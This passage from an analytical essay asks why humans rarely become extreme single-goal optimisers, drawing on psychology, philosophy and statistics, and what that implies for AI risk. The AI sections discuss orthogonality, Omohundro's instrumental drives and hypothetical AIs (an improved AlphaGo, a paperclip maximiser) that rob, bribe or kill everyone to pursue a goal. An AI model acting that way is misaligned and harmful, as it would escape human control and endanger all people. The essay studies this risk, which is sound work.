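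A circuit in the hypothalamus would be hard to test in people. According to an interview published by the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, the region is very small and hard to see with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual way of measuring activity in a living human brain. Researchers can study it more directly in rodents. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats freed trapped rats, but only when they felt friendly towards them. He admits that there could be a simpler explanation, such as rats finding the happy squeaks of other rats rewarding.

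The broader claim that approval is rewarding has better support. In 2008, Keise Izuma and colleagues scanned people's brains while they won money and while they learned that strangers thought well of them. Both activated the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward. The overlap doesn't show where the signal comes from, so it is compatible with Byrnes's circuit and many alternatives.

Evidence about imagined observers is more mixed. In a 2006 study, Melissa Bateson and colleagues put a picture above an honesty box for drinks in a university coffee room. People paid nearly three times as much when the picture showed eyes as when it showed flowers. But when Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled many such experiments in 2017, they found no overall effect of artificial eyes on generosity. A later review by Keith Dear and colleagues found that such pictures did reduce antisocial behaviour.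 Even a clear failure to find an effect would not refute Byrnes, because a picture of eyes is a poor substitute for the opinion of an admired friend.

*Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a rival explanation, in which the mind has a dedicated system for norms. People pick up the rules around them, follow them, and punish those who don't. A person might therefore avoid a forbidden act simply because it is forbidden, with no audience in mind. A reader of *Social drives 2* granted that approval might explain why people punish rule-breakers in a society that already admires punishment, but asked how the practice would begin. Byrnes answered that it could start with ordinary conflicts. If Alice can't have pizza because Beth wants sushi, Alice gets angry with Beth. Onlookers learn that anger at someone reveals what a person cares about, and people then start displaying anger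 to impress those who share their values. This is plausible, but Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked through part of the mechanism.

The choice between these views matters little for explaining the human record. Whether people respond to approval or absorb norms directly, most will find a plan to kill everyone repellent if the people around them do. Under either mechanism, a sect could also replace society's standards with its own.

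### Settling for good enough

People are also bad at maximising, even when they try. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that nobody has the information or the computing power to find the best option in most real situations. Instead, people decide what would be acceptable and take the first option that meets that standard, which Simon called satisficing.

Taking the first option that is good enough is often sensible. Suppose that the quality of flats is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a tenant takes the first one that scores at least 80. They will see five flats on average and end up with one that scores about 90. If they instead viewed a fixed number and chose the best, they would have to see 99 flats to get an average score of 99. Few people would think the extra nine points worth about 94 more viewings.

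Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin tested the idea in an experiment published in 2011. Participants chose among sums of money written as strings of additions and subtractions, so finding the largest took effort. Most people looked through the options one at a time and stopped when they reached a sum that was good enough, as Simon had proposed.

But satisficing limits only how long people search, and the first acceptable option may still be a cruel one. Simon also thought that people's standards rise when good options are easy to find, so a conqueror who satisfices can still want more territory after each success.

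Anna Salamon's *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010) describes a more basic weakness, which is that people often don't look for effective ways to reach their goals. Salamon, who later co-founded an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, discusses a man who wants above all to be a great comedian and prepares by watching old *Garfield* cartoons. Many people similarly train for years "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries, or type all day with two fingers and never try a typing course. She lists eight useful things that people do not do automatically, including asking how they would know whether they had succeeded, finding out how others reached the same goal, testing unfamiliar methods, and concentrating on the ones that work.

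Her explanation starts with a child who fails a calculus test. Most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones, so there is no need to suppose that the child fears success. Most ways of pursuing a goal are similarly ineffective, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard towards the few that work. She adds that the part of the mind that reasons in words has limited control over what people feel like doing. Someone may know that exercise would help them and still stay on the sofa.

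Salamon presents this as her guess, and her evidence is everyday observation. Another possible explanation is that the comedian wants a pleasant evening as well as a career, in which case he balances his wants quite well and only describes himself wrongly. If incompetence is what stops people from being extreme optimisers, training and better tools should produce more of them. But if the main reason is that people want many things, training should make comedians better at their work without making them give up their evenings.

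The smallpox campaign supports the second prediction. Its staff practised many of the habits on Salamon's list and still had lives outside the campaign. They got these habits from an organisation rather than from their own instincts, and an organisation with a worse goal could teach the same habits.

### When one need suppresses the rest

All of these limits can fail in the same person. In *On the Psychology of Extremism* (2021), the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and colleagues propose a general theory of how this happens. They argue that people are moderate because they have several basic needs, and each need rules out some ways of meeting the others. A person who wants both respect and safety will not seek respect by driving into a burning building. Extremism begins when one need becomes so dominant that it suppresses the rest, a state they call motivational imbalance. Actions that the other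 needs had ruled out then become acceptable.

In the 100-hour example, it is as if the weights on friends and music had fallen to zero. The person now spends every hour on work, even though its returns diminish as steeply as before.

Kruglanski and colleagues apply the theory to extreme diets, dangerous sports, addiction, violence and self-sacrifice for good causes. The best evidence is about the theory's separate steps. In experiments from 2002, James Shah, Ron Friedman and Kruglanski briefly flashed the name of a goal that participants cared about, and found that they were then milliseconds slower to recognise words for their other goals. Catalina Köpetz and colleagues reported in 2011 that people accepted fewer ways of reaching a goal when their other goals were on their minds, but accepted more when the main goal became more important. These are small laboratory effects, far removed from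 a life of terrorism, and many findings from brief flashes of words have failed to replicate.

Some older studies show greater imbalance. In the 1940s, the physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues kept 36 volunteers on about half their normal food for 24 weeks. The men became obsessed with food, collected recipes, and lost interest in sex and much else. Their other interests returned as they recovered. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats an hour a day in which they could press one lever for food and another for electrical stimulation of the brain. Some rats starved because they consistently chose the stimulation, which, unlike food, never made them full.

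The volunteers' obsession lasted only as long as the shortage. People normally return to needs they have neglected, so staying fixed on one for decades requires something that suppresses the others. In his work on political violence, Kruglanski emphasises the need for significance, or the wish to matter, together with a story about how to matter and a group that rewards people for acting on it. Martyrdom or conquest would satisfy this need better than extinction, which would leave no one to admire the person responsible.

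The theory's explanations are often circular, because researchers infer that a need is dominant from the extreme behaviour it is supposed to explain. They need an independent measure of what matters to people. Snook, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is a meaningless world easier to destroy?*, come closer to providing one. They ran seven studies with a total of 2,245 participants, most of them activists for various causes, and compared people's general beliefs about the world with their intentions to engage in violent extremism. Across four ideological groups in the United States, only the belief that most things, including people, tend to matter was consistently linked with lower violent intentions.

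The researchers then studied prisoners in Kazakhstan. Jihadist terrorists scored significantly lower on this belief than murderers, rapists and other violent offenders in the same prisons. Imprisonment alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though it might have affected the two groups differently.

Two experiments tested whether changing the belief would reduce violent intentions. In one, Republicans who had endorsed the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 did a ten-day photography exercise meant to help them see more meaning in the world, and their violent intentions fell. The exercise also reduced violent intentions in a general American sample, but this time the belief did not change. So the exercise may work in some other way, and Snook and colleagues accept that this limits what they can say about causes.

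Their result fits the idea of imbalance fairly well, because someone who thinks that most things don't matter has little to weigh against the one cause that does. But the title suggests more than they measured. The participants reported intentions to use violence for causes that mattered to them, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to destroy the world.

### What fanatics hold sacred

Philosophers have tried to describe the state of mind that keeps one commitment above all others. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Fanaticism*, Paul Katsafanas finds that most writers since the sixteenth century agree on three features of the fanatic: wholehearted commitment, rigid certainty, and willingness to impose costs on oneself and others. This is broader than Althaus and colleagues' definition of ideological fanaticism, which requires dividing humanity into good and evil camps.

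In his own account, a fanatic has at least one sacred value. The fanatic may not trade this value for any amount of an ordinary value, may not even consider trading it for most others, and would keep it whatever the arguments against it. If the person with 100 hours treated each hour of work as sacred, no amount of time with friends could make up for losing one, so they would work all 100 hours, however steeply the returns diminished.

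Many sacred values are much less demanding. A parent who would never sell a child only has to refuse. Katsafanas notes that sacred values are common in ordinary religious, political and personal life, and far more widespread than fanaticism, so he adds three conditions for fanaticism. The fanatic needs the value to keep a sense of who they are, believes the value is in danger unless it is widely accepted, and identifies with a group that shares it. An ordinary believer may be untroubled by other people's indifference to their religion, but a fanatic experiences it as a threat.

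These conditions help to explain how fanaticism spreads. Katsafanas describes a movement that might tell its members that outsiders are attacking what they hold dear and are to blame for everything that has gone wrong in their lives. This story appeals to people who already feel humiliated. It gives them a group to belong to and an enemy to fight, and giving it up would mean rebuilding their whole view of the world. They are unlikely to reach satiation, because they see each new failure as further proof of the enemy's guilt.

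The Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik shows how far one person can go in pursuing a cause. He prepared for years, wrote a 1,518-page manifesto, and killed 77 people in one day in July 2011. He planned more patiently than any of the lone attackers who may have wanted extinction. But he wanted Europe to deport its Muslims and restore a patriarchal order, and both aims require Europeans to survive. On Katsafanas's account this is typical, since a fanatic who needs a group and wants others to accept its value needs other people to be alive.

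On Katsafanas's account, somebody could in principle be fanatical about ending humanity, because he regards fanaticism as a way of holding a goal, whatever the goal is. He counts John Brown as a fanatic. Brown killed five supporters of slavery in 1856 and led a raid on a federal armoury in 1859, hoping to start an uprising that would free the slaves. The philosopher Quassim Cassam disagrees with Katsafanas and holds that fanatics always have perverted ideals. Even if Katsafanas is right, a fanatic who wanted extinction would have to find fellow believers for a cause that would kill them too.

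### Psychopathy as a partial test

If social drives keep people from becoming extreme optimisers, people with weak social drives should be more likely to become them. Psychopathy offers a rough test. Psychopaths show little empathy or remorse, and Byrnes suggests that they feel very little or no Approval Reward. He attributes this to low physiological arousal, because in his model arousal multiplies the social rewards but does not affect hunger and most other drives. As a small piece of evidence, he cites the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that sociopaths often appeal for pity. Most people find being pitied humiliating, but someone who doesn't mind can use pity to get things.

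Ana Sanz-García and colleagues combined earlier surveys in 2021 and estimated that 1.2 per cent of adults are psychopaths by the standard clinical checklist, and 4.5 per cent when other measures are included. Even the lower figure would mean about 70 million people alive today. If weak social drives like theirs were enough to turn people into extreme optimisers, the historical record should contain many examples.

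Clinicians mostly describe psychopaths as impulsive, easily bored and self-interested. A psychopath may lie, steal or kill for money or excitement and then lose interest. This suggests that a person without social drives still has the other human wants, which compete with one another and fade once satisfied. Byrnes's theory offers another reason psychopaths may not pursue a single goal. If approval makes the early steps of a long plan feel good, someone who doesn't feel that reward loses much of the motivation for long plans, along with the inhibition against cruel ones. However, he thinks sociopaths can be somewhat more like ruthless planners in certain ways.

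The test is only partial because the checklist partly determines the result. Its 20 items include impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals, so a cold, patient person with one grand aim would score lower than a reckless one. Researchers have also found many of their subjects in prisons, where people who plan badly are easier to find. People who lack social feeling but have ordinary self-control would tell us most, but they have little reason to see a psychologist. Some of them may become the malevolent leaders whom Althaus and Baumann worry about.

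## Whether intelligence or circumstances explain the rarity

Factors other than human psychology could also explain why so few people pursue one goal without limit. Intelligence itself might moderate goals, so that intelligent beings of any kind tend to have sensible ones. Alternatively, people might not be intelligent or reflective enough to be extreme optimisers, in which case smarter agents would be more extreme. Or many people might go to extremes if they weren't held back by rivals of similar strength, dependence on allies, the threat of punishment and short lives.

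These explanations predict different things about clever people, powerful people and large organisations.

| Why extreme optimisers are rare | Cleverer people | More powerful people | Large organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human psychology | About as rarely extreme as anyone else | Still want many things, on a larger scale | Milder than their official goals, because staff have ordinary wants |
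| Intelligence moderates goals | Less extreme | No different, unless they are also cleverer | Milder, if they reason better than individuals |
| People aren't clever enough | More extreme | More extreme, if they can hire good planners | More extreme, for the same reason |
| Circumstances restrain people | Slightly more extreme, if cleverness brings some power | Much more extreme | Much more extreme where rivals and laws are weak |

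### Intelligence, crime and psychopathy

Too few people want to end humanity to test them as a group, so we have to rely on data about milder wrongdoing. Criminals score below average on intelligence tests. *Mediating the Low Verbal Intelligence–Early Adult Offending Relationship With Pro-Aggression Attitudes* summarises a meta-analysis of 131 studies in which Isen found that offenders averaged 85.9 on verbal tests and 93.0 on non-verbal ones, compared with a population average of 100. Long-term studies also suggest that intelligence protects people against offending. Among people at high risk of offending, above-average intelligence is associated with about 2.3 times the odds of not offending. The figure is 1.3 among those at low risk, an association that could be due to chance.

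Crime is a poor measure of what someone wants, though. A clever person who cares only about money has better ways to get it than burglary, and is probably harder to catch.

Research on personality is more relevant. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) combined 94 studies with 46,784 participants. The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was −0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation was −0.13 for antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that rests more on behaviour, and −0.11 for conduct disorder, which doctors diagnose in children.

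These effects are small. Suppose psychopathy scores follow a bell curve, and 12 in every 1,000 people of average intelligence score high enough to count as psychopaths. With a correlation of −0.07, people with an IQ of 130 would score 0.14 standard deviations lower on average, and about 8 in 1,000 would count as psychopaths. A drop of a third is far too small to explain why would-be exterminators are so rare.

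The overall figure also combines opposite effects. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that more intelligent people scored slightly lower on the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as lack of empathy, but slightly higher on the interpersonal ones, such as charm and manipulation. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis of 143 studies, also covers narcissism and Machiavellianism. It reports no meaningful relation between intelligence and any of the three traits, apart from a small negative one with the impulsive, antisocial part of psychopathy.

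Many psychopathy studies test prisoners, and a chaotic life might lower someone's intelligence test score. *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by using tests that 292 London men took as children. Those who had scored higher showed slightly fewer psychopathic traits at 48, except for interpersonal traits, which did not differ significantly.

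Violent extremists are a more relevant group than burglars, because they have a cause. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected the biographies of almost 500 members of violent Islamist groups, mostly from Muslim countries. Of those whose degree subject they could establish, about 45 per cent had studied engineering, several times the share among students in general. Engineering courses in many of these countries admitted only students with high marks, so the finding is some evidence against the view that intelligence leads to moderate goals.

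Engineers were over-represented among radical Islamists, but violent left-wing groups attracted graduates in the humanities and social sciences and hardly any engineers, so the pattern doesn't show that clever people are drawn to extremes in general. Gambetta and Hertog suggest that engineers more often have traits that suit radical Islamism, such as a strong need for order and certainty, and that many had trained for careers that stagnant economies could not offer them. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good jobs, they were not over-represented. Temperament and prospects therefore seem to have mattered more than ability.

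### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

The idea that intelligence moderates goals also has a philosophical defence that doesn't depend on differences among people. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent machine would escape human control concerns general intelligence of the human kind, but at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense but think the two can't be combined into a valid argument.

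Müller and Cannon's example is a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In the usual story, it reasons like Omohundro's chess robot and works out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or improve its chances by killing everyone. A program limited to information about the board could not form these plans, so it becomes dangerous by considering the wider world. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can do this would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

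They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who must keep deciding what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. People can likewise reconsider what they are trying to do with their own lives. Someone raised to care only about counting grains of sand could think it over and stop. If this ability comes with general intelligence, it could explain why so few people spend their lives on monstrous or pointless goals.

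The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligent machine could think about its goals, but asks what standard it would use to judge them. A paperclip maximiser would still want paperclips while it considered whether to protect ecosystems instead, so it would nearly always keep its goal, for the reason Omohundro gave. Häggström describes an exception in which the machine would convert to ecosystem protection, but only for the sake of paperclips. A stronger AI captures it and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it converts. If it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and any paperclips it can find.

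Häggström's answer about Go is that an agent can consider a thought without concluding that it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, an agent whose utility consists only of games won would be wrong to conclude that killing everyone has negative utility when the number of wins stays the same. Häggström suspects that people change their goals so readily because they don't know clearly what they want. He considers a drug addict who robs his poor mother to buy heroin one of the closest human approximations to a wholehearted maximiser.

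He concedes that most of this reasoning would fail if objective moral facts existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. In that case, it would beg the question to assume that a superintelligent machine could keep making paperclips as its only goal. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, but thinks it deserves some probability.

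Even that might not protect people. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome. Häggström recalls a scenario of Bostrom's in which the true morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that discovered this would have reason to convert all matter, including people, into something that produces pleasure more efficiently than a human brain.

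Häggström has the stronger argument about how an agent with a single goal would reason. The human record can't settle the rest of the disagreement, because people who reconsider an ambition usually judge it by other things they want. A lawyer who cuts her hours because she misses her children has changed her plans without needing to discover a moral truth, so both sides can explain her decision. Reflection also doesn't always make people milder. Eduard von Hartmann reflected for much longer than most people do, and concluded that conscious beings should end the world.

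### Whether people are too incoherent to be extreme

If people fail to be extreme optimisers because they plan badly, better planners should come closer. The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected instead that smarter agents behave less coherently, which he called the "hot mess theory of intelligence". He tested the theory by asking acquaintances to rank things.

The fourteen participants all had or were studying for a doctorate and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five judges, including the person who had listed the organisms, then sorted the entries by intelligence. Six others sorted them by coherence, which the instructions described as how well a single fixed set of goals explains an entry's behaviour. Nobody judged both qualities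 or knew the hypothesis, and each judge received the entries in a different random order.

On average, the more intelligent the first group thought an entry was, the less coherent the second group thought it was. This held separately for living creatures, people, organisations and machines. The judges also considered machine learning models much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

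All of this rests on impressions. The judges largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which suggests they understood the question in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein calls the exercise a pilot and points out that clever behaviour may only look incoherent. A crow may be as consistent as a sea anemone but have plans that are harder for us to follow. The list of people was also limited, because its writer didn't want to name anyone who seemed unusually stupid.

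The judges' instructions also mix consistency with narrowness. The person in the previous section who divided 100 hours among work, friends and music was coherent, because every choice served one fixed formula. But someone who practises the cello, answers emails and then goes to the pub might still look incoherent to an observer, while a sea anemone, which mostly eats and stays put, looks focused. The judges may have noticed only that more intelligent creatures want more things, which is not evidence that they pursue those things badly.

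Direct tests of consistency give a different picture, at least among people. In a study that Syngjoo Choi and colleagues published in 2014, more than a thousand Dutch adults made a series of choices between gambles. The researchers checked whether each person's choices could all fit one stable set of preferences. People with more education and higher incomes were more consistent. Education is only a rough proxy for intelligence, and choosing gambles for small sums is a long way from organising a life. But the result suggests that ability can make people more coherent without making them single-minded. (Anthropic has since tried to measure coherence in AI models directly.)

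Even if smarter agents really are less coherent, they could be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein notes that what an agent can achieve is roughly

total ability × share of that ability it uses coherently.

An agent with ten times the ability of another is still five times as effective if it wastes half of that ability and the weaker agent wastes none. In his critical commentary *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub argues that asking how much a system influences its surroundings is more useful than asking how coherent it is. The extermination of Steller's sea cow supports his view, since the hunters wasted much of their catch and had no common plan.

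Grace doubts that humans are too similar in intelligence for a link between intelligence and single-mindedness to show. The best and worst human chess players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. She cites guesses of between 400 and 2,800 points for the gap between amateurs and a player who moves at random. By that measure the human range is wide, so if intelligence tended to make people much more single-minded, some sign of it should appear within that range. However, chess is only one skill, and a trend among people might not continue beyond the most intelligent of them.

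### Equals, allies and short lives

In 1651 the philosopher Thomas Hobbes observed that people are roughly equal in that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others. Anyone who threatens everybody can therefore expect to be stopped. Grace makes the milder point that particularly evil people mostly avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interests.

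Intelligence lets people escape this equality only to a limited extent. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from knowledge that other people built up and from living in a society that trades and coordinates. Within one society, cleverer people get a modestly larger share of what everyone has access to. By her rough figures, Americans with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average intelligence.

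Large projects therefore need many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician whose abilities astonished his colleagues. Someone who wanted to exterminate humanity would need helpers on a similar scale.

Death limits what one person can accumulate. A fortune that grows by 5 per cent a year becomes about seven times as large in 40 years, but about 300 million times as large in 400. No family has sustained that growth for 400 years, partly because heirs spend the money on wants of their own.

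### What corporations add

Grace uses corporations to criticise the case for AI risk, but they also bear on this question because they escape several of these limits. A large company can outlive its founders by centuries. It combines the abilities of thousands of people, so it can design and build an airliner that no individual could. Its goal, profit, is narrower than a person's goals and has no upper limit. If low intelligence and short lives were all that restrained people, companies should be among the most extreme agents on Earth.

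Corporations do seek power and cause harm, but Grace notes that their aims overlap enough with human interests for many people to be glad they exist. The usual reply is that corporations consist of people, who bring ordinary motives to work and can refuse to take part. An executive who wants a larger market share also has a family and cares what neighbours think, so Byrnes's Approval Reward would apply at work too. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested, the company decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military.

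Refusal is not very reliable, however. In 1963 the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported that 26 of 40 men obeyed an experimenter's instructions to give another person what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. In a later version, two confederates posing as participants refused to continue, and only 4 of 40 men went on to 450 volts. People who would not resist alone may do so once somebody else has. An employer can prevent this by keeping tasks separate, so that few employees see the whole plan, or by replacing the first people who object.

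The English East India Company shows what can happen when outside restraints are weak. It had its own army, and in 1765 it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. Famine struck in 1769 and 1770, and historians' estimates of the deaths range from one million to ten million. The Company kept collecting taxes, and its governor, Warren Hastings, reported in 1772 that net revenue for 1771 had been higher than in 1768, before the famine. Parliament began to supervise the Company more closely in 1773, after the Company had run into financial trouble.

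Bengalis died under the East India Company without anyone there having to want them dead, and the ordinary motives of its staff did not save them. The Company did have an interest in keeping some taxpayers alive, just as corporations generally have an interest in keeping their workers and customers alive. The mildness of most corporations is therefore weak evidence that decent employees restrain them, because competitors, courts and the need for workers and customers restrain them too.

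### Telling psychology from circumstances

Giving people more power over others seems to make them behave worse. In an experiment Samuel Bendahan and colleagues published in 2015, 478 participants played games in which leaders decided how much to pay themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers, or with more freedom to choose, more often took options that enriched them and left the group as a whole poorer. In a second experiment, honest people behaved better at first, but power made them behave worse too. The history of mass killing fits this. Totalitarian regimes, which had removed most of the checks on their rulers, account for a majority of the deaths in the dataset Althaus and colleagues compiled.

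But power doesn't seem to narrow what people want. The worst rulers used it for palaces, monuments and heirs as well as for conquest and killing. Lottery wins also change people's circumstances, though by chance and on a much smaller scale. David Cesarini and colleagues reported in 2017 that Swedish winners cut back their work only modestly, with yearly earnings falling by about 1 per cent of the prize. Most carried on with much the same lives, although a lottery prize doesn't free anyone from the law or from needing other people.

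Circumstances help to explain how much harm people do, but they alone would not predict the variety of people's wants, which looks more like a result of psychology. The two explanations are hard to separate further, because every human has had a human brain and none has held lasting power without depending on others. Even a dictator relies on guards who could kill him, and wants to be admired. Human instincts also probably evolved among people who needed one another, so someone who stops needing others for twenty years still has the wants that this need helped to produce.

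## What a sample of human minds can show about other minds

Everyone in the historical record had a human brain, with the same evolved drives and much the same anatomy. This limits what the record can show about other kinds of mind, however many people it contains. Similarly, a pollster who interviews 10,000 residents of one town could still be badly wrong about the country.

The fictional optimist in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* overlooks this when he argues that there is no reason to expect "some random mind" to be ruthless. Byrnes asks how anyone would pick a random mind, since minds don't appear out of nowhere. He adds that AI algorithms, such as A* search (a route-finding procedure), the game-playing program MuZero, and LLMs, differ from one another far more than humans do. The optimist counts both people and LLMs among the minds we have seen, but LLMs learned from human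 writing, so they are at best a partly independent second case.

### How many independent draws the record contains

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a trial assigns treatments to whole hospitals instead of individual patients. Patients at one hospital tend to resemble one another, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand patients from all over the country. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise average. For a group of *n* members, it is

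*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, define ρ as the proportion of the total variation that comes from differences between groups. When ρ is 0, members of a group are no more alike than members of different groups, so each counts as a full observation. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that there is no advantage in measuring more than one member of a group when ρ is 1, because they are all identical. Even a small ρ can matter a great deal in large groups. With a ρ of 0.01, ten patients from one hospital give about as much information as nine independent patients, but a thousand give only as much as 91.

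To apply this to minds, treat each design of mind as a group, with humanity as one of them, and measure how single-mindedly each individual pursues a goal. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *n* gives

1 / (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ).

When *n* is huge, 1/*n* is practically zero and the whole expression approaches 1/ρ.

| ρ | 10 people | 1,000 people | 117 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
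| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 117 billion |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If half of the variation among minds lies between designs, everyone who has ever lived counts as about two draws. Humanity counts as more than one because individual quirks average out over billions of people, whereas a single mind of another design would still have its own quirks. A second intelligent species with a separate evolutionary history would double the evidence, while another 117 billion humans would add practically nothing.

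Two draws can't rule out much. If a share *p* of independently drawn minds were extreme optimisers, the chance of finding none in two draws would be (1 − *p*)², which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.78. Even with a ρ of 0.01, the record would be worth 100 draws, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 per cent, compared with one in 39 billion for independent draws. (These limits are rough, because the formula is meant for averages, not for counts of rare events.)

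Nobody knows what ρ is for minds. Estimating it would require comparing several designs, and humans are the only generally intelligent one with a long record. People's guesses will depend on what they already believe about intelligence and goals. Someone who thinks that general intelligence leads to sensible goals will expect designs to differ little, which makes ρ small and the human sample informative. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis has no reason to expect the differences to be small. The formula can't settle this dispute, but it shows that the size of the human population can't settle it either.

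The formula also treats humanity as a random draw from the designs one wants to know about. But AI developers look for systems that work and that people will pay for, which could make AI more or less human-like than a random draw would be.

### Three hypotheses about intelligence

The human record can still rule something out. Consider three hypotheses:

- General intelligence almost always produces extreme optimisers.
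- It produces them only when combined with certain motivations.
- It almost never produces them, whatever the motivations.

Bayes's theorem describes how evidence should change our confidence in each hypothesis. As the philosopher Teruji Thomas writes in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), evidence "shifts probability towards hypotheses that make [it] likely", in proportion to how likely they make it. The evidence here is that extreme optimisers are very rare among people whose aims we know.

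All the numbers in this example are invented, and each hypothesis starts with the same probability. If the first were true, humans would have to be a bizarre exception, so the record gets a probability of 0.1 per cent. If the second were true, the record would depend on whether humans happened to evolve the dangerous motivations. A species whose members raise children for years and depend on one another probably would not evolve them, so the record gets 80 per cent. If the third were true, the record would be almost exactly what one would expect, so it gets 99 per cent.

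| Extreme optimisers arise | Probability before | Chance of the human record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 33.3% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Only with certain motivations | 33.3% | 80% | 44.7% |
| Almost never | 33.3% | 99% | 55.3% |

Each value in the last column is the product of the two values before it, divided by the sum of the three products. The first hypothesis becomes nearly 600 times less probable. The other two started out equally probable and are now at about 45% and 55%, so the record is only weak evidence for one over the other.

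The 80 per cent is the chance that the human design lacks the dangerous motivations, so it should be applied once, not once for each person. If the design lacks them, practically everyone does, and the hundredth mild person is no more surprising than the second. Applying the 80 per cent separately to just 100 people would wrongly give the record a probability of 0.8^100, or about two in ten billion, under the second hypothesis, which would then seem to fit the record as badly as the first.

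The result depends on that figure. Someone who thought that most evolved minds would have dangerous motivations might put it at 20 per cent, and the record would then favour the third hypothesis over the second by about five to one. That is some evidence, but it is still far weaker than the evidence against the first hypothesis.

In the same example, suppose the chance that a new AI system will be an extreme optimiser is 95 per cent under the first hypothesis and 0.1 per cent under the third. Under the second, that chance equals the chance that the system has the dangerous motivations.

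| Chance that the AI has the dangerous motivations | Chance of an extreme optimiser, ignoring the human record | Chance after taking it into account |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 35% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 48% | 22% |
| 90% | 62% | 40% |

Here the human record is reassuring in every row, because the first hypothesis had been contributing almost 32 percentage points of the risk. The remaining risk depends almost entirely on the left-hand column, and human behaviour provides little evidence about that column.

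Someone who never believed the first hypothesis will get much less reassurance, and the main pessimists don't seem to have believed it. When the optimist in Byrnes's dialogue accuses him of treating ruthlessness as the "true core nature of intelligence", Byrnes says the question is above his pay grade. His forecast is about systems that search for ways to achieve their goals and lack anything like human social instincts. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also fits the second hypothesis much better than the first. Omohundro's claim about AI drives is closer to the first, but he was describing systems more capable than any person.

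To separate the last two hypotheses, we would need to compare minds that are equally intelligent but want different things. The nearest human cases give conflicting evidence. Keys's hungry volunteers became more single-minded, presumably without much change in intelligence, which slightly favours the second hypothesis. Psychopaths mostly don't become single-minded, despite their weak social drives, which slightly favours the third. Both groups still had human brains and most of the usual human wants.

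### Histories nobody could record

The historical record also cannot include a successful attempt to kill all humans, because nobody would have survived to study it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, give this kind of gap its name and argue that it makes catastrophes look rarer than they are. They mainly discuss natural hazards such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions. In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens in some period with probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. Among the histories that still contain people, the proportion with a catastrophe in their past is

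*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, that comes to 0.05/0.55, or one in 11. The true probability is one in two, so it is 5.5 times what the survivors' histories suggest. The general formula for this factor is

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*.

It grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical frequencies for events that would certainly kill everyone.

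At the other extreme, when everyone is sure to survive, *Q* and the factor are both 1, so there is no distortion. This covers most of the evidence about omnicidal people, because wishes, manifestos and plots that the police stop in time kill nobody. Evidence from attempts is also barely distorted if they nearly always fail. For an attempt that succeeds once in a million tries, as in the earlier six-step example, the factor differs from 1 by about one part in a million.

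A high rate of attempts could therefore stay hidden only if attempts usually succeeded, and probably no leader has ever had the weapons for that.

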